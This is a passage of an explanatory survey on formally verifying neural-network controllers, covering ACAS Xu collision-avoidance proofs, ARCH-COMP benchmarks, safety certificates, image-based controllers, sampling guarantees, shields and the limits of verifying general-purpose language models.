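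A wider box also loosens the bounds on the scores, which adds advisories to the list. With five advisories possible at every step, there could be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, boxes after 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues keep at most five boxes. When there are more, they merge the two closest boxes that share an advisory, but the merged box also includes the space between them. Starting from a small box delays these effects, so reachability tools usually divide the starting set into many parts and analyse each one separately.

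### ACAS Xu from first detection

Clavière and colleagues applied this method to encounters in which both aircraft are at the same altitude, which require only five of the 45 networks. Both aircraft hold constant speeds, 700 feet per second for the ownship and 600 for the intruder, and the intruder flies straight. The ownship first detects the intruder 8,000 feet away, with "clear of conflict" in force, and the analysis covers 20 seconds.

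The intruder's possible starting positions form a circle around the ownship. A single box around this circle would also contain its centre, where the aircraft have already collided. Clavière and colleagues therefore cut the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the intruder's possible headings into 316 intervals of 0.01 radians, giving 198,764 starting cells. If they could not prove a cell safe, they cut it into eight parts and tried again, up to twice.

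After about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, Clavière and colleagues had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. Some of the remaining states may lead to real collisions, or the boxes may only have grown too wide to prove those states safe. The proved share fell to about 75% for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right, compared with 85 to 100% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that these encounters are the most critical. These cases also took by far the longest to analyse, so the low share may partly reflect how hard they are to verify.

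The proof applies only to one pair of speeds and to late detection. In a head-on encounter at these speeds, the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other less than six seconds after detection. The starting set excludes cases where the system began avoiding the intruder from farther away and a turn command is already active when the intruder is at 8,000 feet.

### ACAS Xu from the collision backwards

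Bak and Tran work backward from collisions. They allow any ownship speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, any intruder speed up to 1,200, and every starting position just outside the networks' range of 60,760 feet. Their assumptions about behaviour favour the system, with perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and immediately, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies straight. Sensor noise and pilot error therefore cannot explain a failure under these conditions.

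They divide the near-collision states into cells and trace each cell backward in time, one second per step. For a given advisory, the motion over that second is linear, so they can compute exactly where the aircraft must have been. They keep only the earlier states in which the network would have issued that advisory, then repeat. If no earlier states remain, the collision cannot happen. If the search reaches a state outside the networks' range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

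Bak and Tran round the state before it reaches the network so that they don't have to bound the network's output. They first rounded positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second, and headings to 1.5 degrees. The network then receives only finitely many different inputs, and the program can run it on each one. This works for a network of any size or type, as long as it has few input variables.

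The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells of near-collision states:

| What was divided | Cells |
|---|---|
| Position of the ownship | 4 |
| Speed of the ownship | 11 |
| Speed of the intruder | 12 |
| Heading of the ownship | 240 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |
| Vertical separation: already lost, or shrinking | 2 |

The search usually found a collision in under a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the starting states on the original system, without rounding, and collisions occurred there too.

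In one encounter, the ownship began turning as soon as the intruder came within range but was too slow to get out of the way. Extending the range might fix this. In a more troubling encounter, a faster intruder was coming from behind and the ownship was already moving away from its path. The network turned the ownship back into that path, so the system caused a collision that would not have happened without it.

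A third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, points to a fault in how the network receives angles. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's direction passed from −π to π. The two values describe the same direction but are far apart as inputs, as with the headings in property 3. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

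Bak and Tran also tried to prove the system safe for fast ownships, with speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Using a finer grid, they checked 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The proof holds only for the version of the system that rounds its inputs, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle in about 0.4 seconds, so a near collision could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets would extend the method to continuous time. The collisions they found in other cases do not depend on either simplification.

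Random simulation would have found some of these failures, but not the extreme ones. When the aircraft started at the same altitude, an average of 17 in every 1.5 million simulations ended in a near collision, compared with 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. Across all 150 million same-altitude simulations, the fastest ownship to fail was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 882.

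These results are compatible with those of Clavière and colleagues, who fixed the speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second. Many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder.

### What closed-loop tools can verify

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, compares tools for closed-loop verification on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how five tools performed on 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The table lists eight of the benchmarks, with the width of the starting set in each state variable.

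| Benchmark | State variables | Widths of the starting set | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 0.175 for the angle, 0.2 for its rate of change | 1 s | Four tools verified it |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0.05 for each coordinate, 0.01 for angle and speed | 10 s | Three tools verified it |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.1 or 0.2 | 10 s | One tool verified it, from a smaller set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 36 for each coordinate, 0.56 for each velocity | 40 s | No tool verified it |
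| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 20 and 1 for the cars' positions, 0.2 for their speeds | 5 s | All five tools verified it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 0.8 for six variables, 0 for the others | 5 s | Two tools verified it |
| Airplane | 12 | 1 for six variables, 0 for the others | 2 s | Four tools found a violation |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the advisory | 4 feet for altitude, 0 for the others | 10 steps | Safe in some cases, unsafe in others |

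The number of state variables is a poor predictor of whether a tool can verify a system. The tool CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in 30 seconds, but no tool could verify the four-variable docking problem. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its safety condition, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. They suspect that the cart-pole is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. If each step widened the enclosure of reachable states by just 1%, the enclosure would be about 145 times as wide at the end. CORA verified the cart-pole only after shrinking the region of starting states to 40% of its width in every dimension, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

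The choice of tool also matters. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only from a starting set a hundredth as wide. NNV needed 1,400 parts for the single pendulum, which has only two state variables.

VerticalCAS is a system related to ACAS Xu that advises climbs and descents. Its requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response to an advisory, but the tools checked only two simplified versions, in which the pilot always chooses the middle value or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Three tools gave the same results on all eight resulting cases, three safe and five unsafe. A pilot who varies the response could fly a path that neither version covers, so the three safety proofs do not establish the full requirement.

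Progress between 2024 and 2025 was modest. The benchmarks and hardware stayed the same, and the returning tools verified one more case.

### Functions that prove safety for all time

A proof that covers five seconds of a cruise controller's operation guarantees nothing about what happens after that. One way to remove the time limit is to find a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state of the system. If V always falls as the system runs, an argument about a single step covers every later step.

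Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a certificate that proves two things at once: the system reaches a goal, and it avoids unsafe states on the way. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, it must meet three conditions:

| For every state x … | … this must hold |
|---|---|
| in the starting set | V(x) ≤ β |
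| outside the goal, with V(x) ≤ β | V(x) − V(next state) ≥ ε |
| in the unsafe set | V(x) ≥ α |

The system starts with V at β or below, and each step lowers V by at least ε until the system reaches the goal. It can't enter an unsafe state, because V would have to rise to α. If V has a lower limit, it can't fall by ε forever, so the system must eventually reach the goal.

Suppose a system has one state variable x, and its controller outputs −x/2, so that each step halves x. The system starts between −1 and 1, the goal is to get between −0.1 and 0.1, and states at or beyond −2 or 2 are unsafe. The function V(x) = |x| meets the conditions with β = 1, α = 2 and ε = 0.05, because outside the goal each step lowers V by |x|/2, which is more than 0.05. Checking the conditions proves, without simulating any path, that the system reaches the goal within 20 steps, although it needs only four from x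 = 1.

A barrier function proves only that the system stays safe. It must meet the first and third conditions, but the second can be weakened to require only that a step from a state with V at or below β does not take V above β. A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles at a resting point. The function is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step.

Each condition is an implication over a region, like any other property in this field. To check the second condition, a verifier treats the controller, the plant's one-step equation and two copies of V as a single larger network. The region is much wider than for a property such as ACAS Xu property 3, because it includes every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β. All the state variables normally vary widely across it, so the effective input dimension equals the full state dimension, which was at most six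 in the certificate benchmarks of the 2026 competition.

Mandal and colleagues tested certificates on a spacecraft that must dock with another without exceeding a speed limit. The state consists of two coordinates and two velocities. A controller with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but kept to the speed limit in only 5%, which suggests that docking is easier to learn than docking safely. Docking usually took 50 steps or more, and checking 50 steps directly would mean joining 50 copies of the network into one problem.

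The controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate has two layers of 30. A program trains both, and a verifier then searches for states that break the conditions. The program adds points near each counterexample to the training data and trains again. This repeats until the verifier finds no counterexamples or 12 hours have passed.

With the standard form of certificate, only one run succeeded, and its starting region was the smallest tested, a square 2 metres wide. Fixing V in advance inside the goal and in the unsafe set left the network less to learn and extended the method to a square 6 metres wide. For larger areas, Mandal and colleagues built the certificate in stages. The first controller covers a small area around the target. Each later controller only has to bring the spacecraft into an area from which an earlier certificate already guarantees success. Five stages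 covered a square 22 metres wide and took a little over 5.7 hours, including training.

The result does not solve the docking benchmark from ARCH-COMP, which uses a different controller and starting positions at least 70 metres away along each axis. The certificate also applies only at the discrete time steps. The method is better suited to producing a verifiable controller than to checking an existing one, because it retrains the controller until a certificate works. If it finds no such certificate, the controller may still be safe.

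### Properties that follow from a proof about the plant

An engineer can also begin with a proof about the plant instead of training a certificate. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are safe in each situation without choosing among them. They use a logic for physical systems to prove that any controller whose actions stay within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. A verifier then only has to show that the network's actions stay within it.

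Their main example is a car that follows another one driving at constant speed. A simplified version shows where the network's property comes from. Let d be the distance to the car in front, v the speed at which the gap is closing, B the strongest braking available and T the time between decisions. Full braking can prevent a collision if

d > v²/(2B)

This condition is an invariant: if it holds now and the controller chooses only safe actions, it will hold at every later decision. An acceleration a is safe if the condition will still hold T seconds from now. As long as the gap is still closing at that point, this means

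d − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B)

Suppose the gap is 50 metres and closing at 20 metres per second, the strongest braking is 5 metres per second squared, and the controller decides once a second. Full braking needs 40 metres, so the invariant holds. If the car keeps its speed for another second, the gap shrinks to 30 metres, less than the 40 metres needed to stop. The inequality shows that the car must brake at more than about 2.3 metres per second squared. The network may output any braking from there up to the maximum, so training can still balance safety against comfort.

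The verifier must therefore show that whenever the state satisfies the invariant, the network's acceleration satisfies the envelope. This is an open-loop property, and the verifier does not need to follow the car through time because the plant proof already covers the car's motion. Teuber and colleagues prove that if the plant proof is valid and a sound verifier finds no counterexample, the complete system is safe for unlimited time.

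Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't directly handle the squares in these inequalities. Teuber and colleagues wrote a program that replaces the curved boundaries with straight ones, passes the queries to an ordinary verifier, and uses exact reasoning where the approximation is inconclusive. They report proofs that some VerticalCAS scenarios remain safe indefinitely, and for unsafe scenarios they list all the regions that contain counterexamples.

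Finding the envelope and the invariant takes expertise, although for systems such as airborne collision avoidance they have already been published. The envelope can also be stricter than necessary. A network that leaves it might recover later, so a counterexample to the property does not always lead to a collision.

### Checking only the states where the choice matters

In most states, a controller can choose any action now and still avoid a collision later. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues verify the network only in critical states, where the system stays safe only if the controller chooses correctly now. If the network chooses correctly in every critical state, and the encounter starts early enough for a collision to be avoidable, no collision can occur.

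They tested the idea on a simplified game in which two aircraft fly towards each other at equal horizontal speed. The intruder tries to cause a collision and can change its vertical speed at up to three quarters of the ownship's maximum rate. This is a harsher assumption than having the intruder fly straight. The controller was a small network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

Genin and colleagues divided the states into 23.2 million cubes by relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time until the aircraft meet. Only 185,000 cubes, or 0.8%, were critical, so checking only those eliminated more than 99% of the checks. A solver verified the network on just 21,400 critical cubes and found counterexamples in over 90% of the remaining critical cubes.

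Ordinary testing could have missed much of this, because only 9.9% of randomly chosen encounters entered a critical cube. The count probably overstates the danger somewhat. Genin and colleagues replaced the exact limits on safe acceleration with stricter, simpler ones, and some counterexamples may violate only those. Even a real violation leads to a collision only if the intruder exploits it.

The method reduces the number of cubes to check, but someone still has to work out which ones are critical. That was manageable with three state variables and simple motion, but would be much harder with more variables.

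### What every closed-loop proof assumes

Each of these proofs depends on a model of the plant. The ACAS Xu studies assume that the ownship starts turning at once, but a real aircraft must bank first, and a remote pilot may hesitate. At 700 feet per second, a strong turn moves the ownship about 1,790 feet sideways in ten seconds. If the turn begins three seconds late, the ownship moves only about 890 feet sideways in the same ten seconds. In the cruise control example, the invariant assumes that the car in front keeps its speed. If that car brakes hard, a distance that satisfied the invariant may be too short.

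Another assumption is that the network receives the true state. A reachability tool can allow for sensor error by widening the box before it bounds the scores, but a wider box allows more possible advisories and makes the proof harder. Bak and Tran describe an earlier method that could handle sensor error, imprecise turns and pilot delay. It worked on a simpler collision avoidance system, with smaller networks and one fixed speed for each aircraft, and still took 227 hours of processor time to analyse 74 million parts.

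Whether a system meets its requirement can depend on how often the controller runs, as the single pendulum in ARCH-COMP shows. Four tools modeled the network as reading the state every 0.05 seconds and holding its output constant in between, and all four proved that the pendulum meets the requirement. The fifth tool, immrax, modeled the network as responding continuously, and in that model a pendulum released from one corner of the starting set did not reach the required range within half a second. If an engineer changes how often a controller runs, even to make it react faster, the old proof no longer applies and the verifier has to check the system again.

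## Can the dimension limit be eased, and at what price?

Most of the closed-loop proofs assume that the controller receives the system's state as a few numbers, such as distances and speeds. A controller that steers by camera instead receives an image with a hundred to millions of pixel values. No verifier can cover a wide region of images by splitting the range of every pixel. Researchers have found several ways to work around this limit, but each has a drawback, usually a narrower guarantee or a controller that performs less well.

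### Replacing pixels with a few inputs

Images are difficult to verify over partly because they have so many pixels, and partly because no box of pixel values describes a condition such as "a pedestrian is ahead". A pedestrian can appear anywhere in the image, in dark or light clothes, so a box that holds all such images also holds countless images with no pedestrian. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there was no established method for modelling the range of images a system might meet in the real world.

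Some sensors are simple enough to model exactly. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, studied a robot that measures distances with LiDAR, a laser scanner. If a beam leaves the robot at angle φ and hits a wall at x = 10, its length is (10 − x)/cos φ, a linear function of the robot's position. The formula holds as long as the beam hits the same wall, so Sun and colleagues divide the workspace into regions where the whole scan is a linear function of position. Within each region, the scan acts like one more layer of weighted sums, and the verifier can work with the robot's position instead of the scan.

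Camera images have no such formula, but a network can learn to imitate them. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a network that steers a taxiing Cessna from a wing camera. (The Katz who led the work on Reluplex is a different researcher.) The controller takes an image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 inputs. Their method has three steps:

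1. Collect images together with the state that produced each one. They took 10,000 from a flight simulator, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and its heading up to 30 degrees off.
2. Train a generator, a network that turns a state into a plausible image. Besides the position and heading, it takes two latent variables, which account for whatever the state leaves out, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
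3. Connect the generator's output to the controller's input and verify the two as a single network.

The combined network has four inputs instead of 128. The researchers divided the ranges of position and heading into 128 intervals each, which gave 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angle over all values of the latent variables, and a reachability analysis then followed the aircraft from cell to cell. Dividing the range of each of the 128 pixels into only two intervals would have given 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

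The analysis proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with its heading at most 10 degrees off, reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. It was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably have no room to turn.

This proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To estimate how much that leaves out, Sydney Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. They used this measure to identify a poor generator that had left out parts of the centreline. But the measure can't detect anything missing from the training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

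The proof has smaller gaps too. The generator produced odd artefacts when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so the researchers kept only values between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the possible pairs. They report that this hardly changed the distances. The generator is also unlikely to reproduce a real image exactly, so the proof may not cover even the training images. Allowing a small change to every pixel of a generated image would help, but it would bring back the 128 inputs, though with narrow ranges.

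### Learning to recognise the region

A property can also cover real images if a second network recognises which images the property applies to. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied this idea to an Audi network that takes images of the road and computes the next point to drive to. One property was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

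People label training images according to whether the road bends right, and a small network called a characteriser is trained to predict those labels from the values in one of the last layers of Audi's network. The verifier then searches for values in that layer that make the characteriser predict "bends right" and the remaining layers produce a forbidden output. It doesn't have to model the pixels or the earlier layers.

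The verifier still needs limits on the values in that layer. Limits derived from every possible combination of pixel values are sound, but they lead to counterexamples that correspond to images without texture, which experts reject as irrelevant. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the training images, and sometimes also the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. Their proof assumes that the values stay within these limits on the road. A monitor in the car checks this for every image and warns if they don't.

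With this assumption, they proved some properties, including that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on there, and they suspected the network itself was the reason. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the characteriser did little better than chance, probably because the network had discarded that information by its last layers.

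The proof also doesn't cover images that the characteriser wrongly rejects. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characteriser fails to recognise it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on all the training images. When bends are rare, this probability can be close to 1 even if the proof leaves out a sizeable share of them. For example, if 2% of images show such a bend and the characteriser misses a tenth of them, γ is 0.2% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.8%.

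### Checking a network in pieces

The Audi proof depends on an assumption about one layer that the monitor checks but nobody has proved. Assume-guarantee reasoning also splits a proof around an assumption, but it proves the assumption too. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule for a system with two components. If one component satisfies a property P whenever an assumption A holds, and the other component guarantees A, then the whole system satisfies P.

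The two components can be the early and late layers of one network. In the two-input example, the early part computes h₁ and h₂ from the inputs, and the late part adds them to get y. Suppose A is the assumption that h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2. The early part satisfies A, but A also allows the late part to output 4, so the rule doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5. If A is instead h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, the late part is trivial to verify, but proving A for the early part is as hard as the original problem. A useful assumption is strong enough to prove the bound on y but easier to prove than the original problem, and the 2018 paper calls finding one the main challenge of the method.

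*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) automates the search. Its framework, CoVeNN, divides a verification problem into a series of smaller ones, passes each to an existing verifier, and repeatedly refines the assumptions. CoVeNN is meant to ease the memory limit, because networks are growing faster than the memory of graphics processors. To illustrate the problem, the paper plots the memory that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use on residual networks (a common design for image recognition) with 3 to 36 blocks.

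Splitting the network into pieces can also save time. The work of computing a full set of CROWN bounds grows with the square of the number of layers, so splitting 36 layers of equal size into six pieces of six reduces it from 36² = 1,296 units to 6 × 6² = 216. But each cut discards some of the dependence between neurons, as in the example, which makes the bounds looser.

Verifying a network in pieces gives the same guarantee as verifying it whole, provided that every piece is proved. A failed proof is less conclusive, because a counterexample to a later piece may use neuron values that no real input produces. The method helps with deep networks that don't fit in memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of inputs, and the first piece still has to cover the whole input region.

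### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks that do a similar job can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. A network with a single neuron, y′ = ReLU(2x₁), is easier to verify than the two-input example. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of y′, from 0 to 2, in one pass, which proves y′ ≤ 2.5, while the original needed splitting or a tighter relaxation. The two outputs agree wherever x₁ ≥ |x₂| but differ by up to 1 elsewhere. For example, at (0, 1), y is 1 and y′ is 0. If the original was the better controller, switching to the simpler network makes the proof easier but loses some accuracy.

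Certified training makes this exchange automatically. At each training step, the program computes bounds on the output over a box of inputs, then adjusts the weights to improve ordinary performance and tighten the bounds. In the digit classifiers that Salman and colleagues tested, this kind of training almost closed the gap between the classifiers' actual robustness and the robustness that a single-neuron relaxation could prove.

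Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to controllers. Suppose every measurement can be wrong by up to ε. Their program encloses all the possible measurements in a zonotope, passes it through the network and obtains a set that contains every output the error could cause. For a network that predicts a single number, the quantity that training minimises is

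½(c − t)² + (η/ε) ln(w)

where c is the centre of the output set, t is the target, w is the set's width, and η determines how much the width matters. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards a narrow set. For the controller itself, training increases the expected reward and shrinks the set of possible actions in the same way.

On the benchmarks, reachability analysis could verify the resulting controllers for measurement errors up to nine times as large as it could for controllers trained by other methods. Some of the other methods trained controllers against simulated attacks. Those controllers resisted the attacks they had trained on, but their provable worst-case reward was no better than after ordinary training.

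Wendl and colleagues also ran four closed-loop tools on two controllers for a navigation task in which a vehicle must avoid an obstacle. The table shows the verification times in seconds.

| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 20.7 |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4.5 |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 |

All the tools, including those that don't use zonotopes, verified the second controller, so the gain does not depend on using the same kind of set for training and verification.

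The faster of their two versions took 58 to 85% longer to train than the ordinary method. A more important drawback is that the resulting controllers were more cautious. With small measurement errors or none, they could do worse than ordinary ones, and the one for a simplified quadrotor flew more slowly and reached its goal later. Training also doesn't prove that a controller is safe, so someone still has to verify it. The dynamics of a simulated hopping robot were too complex for existing verification tools, and the researchers could only show that its controller withstood attacks better. The controllers were also small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The experiments therefore show that training can make verification much easier on small problems, but they don't show that it stops the work from growing with the number of inputs.

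### Counting violations is harder than finding one

Computing an exact violation rate is harder than ordinary verification, as is mapping where a property fails so engineers know which inputs to retrain on.

The formula from the NP-completeness proof illustrates why:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₄)

The formula is true for 12 of the 16 assignments. Showing one of them proves that a solution exists, but not how many there are. The counting versions of the problems in NP form the class #P, pronounced "sharp P".

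Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because the count also answers that question. It can be much harder. When every clause contains only two variables, there is a fast algorithm for finding a solution but no known fast algorithm for counting them all.

Marzari and colleagues note that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-hard, and that listing all the safe regions is at least as hard because the list would give the count. No deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee even a count within a constant factor of the true one, unless P = NP.

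Their program, ε-ProVe, therefore uses random samples:

1. Draw a fixed number of random inputs from a box and run the network on each.
2. If every one meets the property, label the box safe. If every one violates it, label the box unsafe.
3. If the results are mixed, cut the box in two and repeat with each half.
4. Stop when a box reaches a minimum size ε, and leave it out of the safe list.

The samples may miss some outputs, so a box on the safe list can still contain violations. But on the two small networks whose exact maps took more than three hours each, the method finished in under half a second. It classed 78.5% of one region as safe (the true figure is 79.1%) and 43.7% of the other (the true figure is 44.5%).

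It also handled a robot controller with 22 inputs in about a minute, returning 545 safe boxes that covered 64.7% of the region. A million random samples suggested that 67.6% was safe, without identifying which parts were safe. For property 2 on one ACAS Xu network, it covered 97.5% of the region with 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds. On two other problems, one of them from ACAS Xu, it labelled the whole region safe, and a conventional verifier confirmed this.

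### What a sample can guarantee

The number of samples follows from a short calculation. Suppose violating inputs fill a share v of a box. A random input misses them with probability 1 − v, so n independent inputs all miss them with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. To be 99.9% confident of noticing any share above 0.5%, the engineer needs

0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.001,

which requires n ≥ 1,379. If the program labels 10,000 boxes and the engineer wants 99.9% confidence in all of them together, the chance of error for each box must be about 10,000 times smaller. The number of samples per box then rises to only about 3,200. Marzari and colleagues use 3,500.

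This calculation doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so sampling avoids the exponential growth. But the guarantee allows up to 0.5% of every "safe" box to be unsafe. If violations fill one millionth of a box, the chance that all 3,500 samples miss them is 99.65%. A controller that made one decision a second, with inputs spread evenly over that box, would violate the property about once every 12 days. Detecting so small a share of violations with 99.9% confidence takes about 6.9 million samples, and no finite number of samples can show that the share is zero.

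With many inputs, a region can also span most of each input's range and still fill only a small share of the volume. A box that covers the same share of every input's range and fills 0.5% of the volume covers 35% of each range with five inputs and 79% with 22. A violating region that wide could therefore fit within the permitted error.

The number of inputs also returns in the guarantee about how much of the true safe area the method finds. Suppose the safe area consists of boxes at least k times as wide as ε in each direction. Under certain conditions, the method finds at least

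((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

of the area, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, this is 33% with five inputs and 0.7% with 22. One of the conditions is that εᵈ must exceed the permitted error. With an error of 0.5% and five inputs, ε would have to be more than a third of the full range, and k could not even reach 3, the smallest value for which the formula promises anything. The measured coverage was far better than this, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

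Conformal methods also turn samples into a guarantee, but it covers the next case instead of the whole region. Suppose an engineer tests a controller in 999 random encounters and gives each a score that rises as the output gets closer to a violation. If the next encounter comes from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 encounters is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one outscores all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 1,000. If none of the 999 reached a violation, the next encounter is safe with probability at least 99.9%. The argument holds for any network with any number of inputs.

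That probability is an average over all the sets of 999 encounters that the engineer might have drawn, so a lucky set can make a poor controller look good. The formula behind ε-ProVe instead gives 99.9% confidence, from the same data, that at least 99.3% of encounters are safe. Both figures apply only while the distribution of encounters stays the same, which it doesn't if the aircraft moves to busier airspace or someone deliberately looks for the failures. And 99.9% safety per encounter still allows about ten failures in 10,000 encounters, which would be unacceptable for collision avoidance.

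### Verifying a fallback instead of the network

A network that is too complex to verify can still be part of a verified system if a simpler controller can override it. The simpler controller and the check that triggers it are together called a shield.

Suppose a state variable s has to stay between −1 and 1. Each step adds the controller's action a and a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 to s. The fallback chooses a = −s/2, so the next state is s/2 plus the disturbance. From anywhere in the safe range, that puts s between −0.6 and 0.6. This interval lies inside the safe range, so the same argument applies at every later step, and the fallback is safe indefinitely.

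The proof doesn't depend on the network, so a network of any size can propose the actions. Before each action takes effect, the shield computes the range of states it could lead to. If s is 0.7 and the network proposes a = 0.1, the next state will be between 0.7 and 0.9, so the shield allows the action. If the network proposes a = 0.25, the next state could be as high as 1.05, so the shield substitutes the fallback's action, −0.35, and s ends up between 0.25 and 0.45.

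In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) build such shields for much larger systems. A standard method from control engineering produces a family of linear controllers, whose actions are weighted sums of the state variables. A search program then selects which controller acts in each time interval and checks the reachable set at every step. The shield is in place while the network trains, so training can focus on performance.

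They report verifying systems with over 800 dimensions. ARCH-COMP's network-controlled systems had at most 12 state variables, but the two figures are not comparable because the larger systems have linear controllers. A linear system with a linear controller has no ReLUs to split. Each step multiplies the state by a matrix, which has 640,000 entries for 800 variables, and a computer handles that easily.

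The method requires a plant with linear dynamics and bounded noise. Xiong and Jagannathan suggest approximating a nonlinear plant with a linear one and treating the error as extra noise, but more noise makes the reachable sets larger and the proof harder. In general, the guarantee holds with high probability and for a fixed number of steps. It extends beyond those steps when a later reachable set lies inside an earlier one, as in the small example.

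A shield also reduces performance when it intervenes unnecessarily. It must act while the fallback can still recover, so it blocks some risky actions that the network could have handled. If it intervenes at nearly every step, the system performs no better than the fallback. The control envelope that Teuber and colleagues verify in advance could serve as a similar check during operation, with the same risk of excessive caution.

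Finally, the check requires an accurate estimate of the state. A shield could keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway if a separate, reliable sensor measured the aircraft's position. If the position came only from the network that processes the camera images, an error in its estimate would affect the shield as well.

### General-purpose models

Each of these methods requires someone to define the situations and outcomes that matter, whether with bounds, a generator, a classifier or a set of unsafe states. It's unclear whether anyone can do this for a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot.

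Some properties of a language model are easy to state, such as that it never outputs a particular password or that it is stable under small changes to a word's vector. A simple filter can enforce the first without analysing the network. But a property about requests for help with a weapon has no obvious input region, since the same request can be written in any language, framed as a story or spread over many messages. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ texts of 1,000 tokens, and no simple bounds separate the dangerous requests in this finite set from the others.

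The forbidden outputs are just as hard to define. The same paragraph of chemistry may be harmless in a textbook but dangerous if it supplies the missing step in someone's plan. Its effect depends on who reads it and what else they know, and neither is part of the output.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes stating the requirement in terms of effects on the world instead. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Co-author Clark Barrett also worked on Reluplex.

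The closed-loop studies of ACAS Xu have the same structure, with the motion of two aircraft as the world model and near collisions as the unacceptable effects. An advisory is unsafe if it leads to a near collision, so nobody has to list the forbidden advisories for each situation. Similarly, a chatbot's specification could prohibit injuries or damage, and the world model would predict which sentences lead to them, so nobody would have to sort sentences into safe and dangerous ones.

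Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such a world model is out of reach for the most concerning threats. Physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules from which a program could deduce what will happen. For example, a specification that forbids a model from helping to design a dangerous virus would need a rule that determines from a genetic sequence whether the virus would harm people, and biology has no complete rule for this. Even with complete rules, the proof would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect in sufficient detail. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

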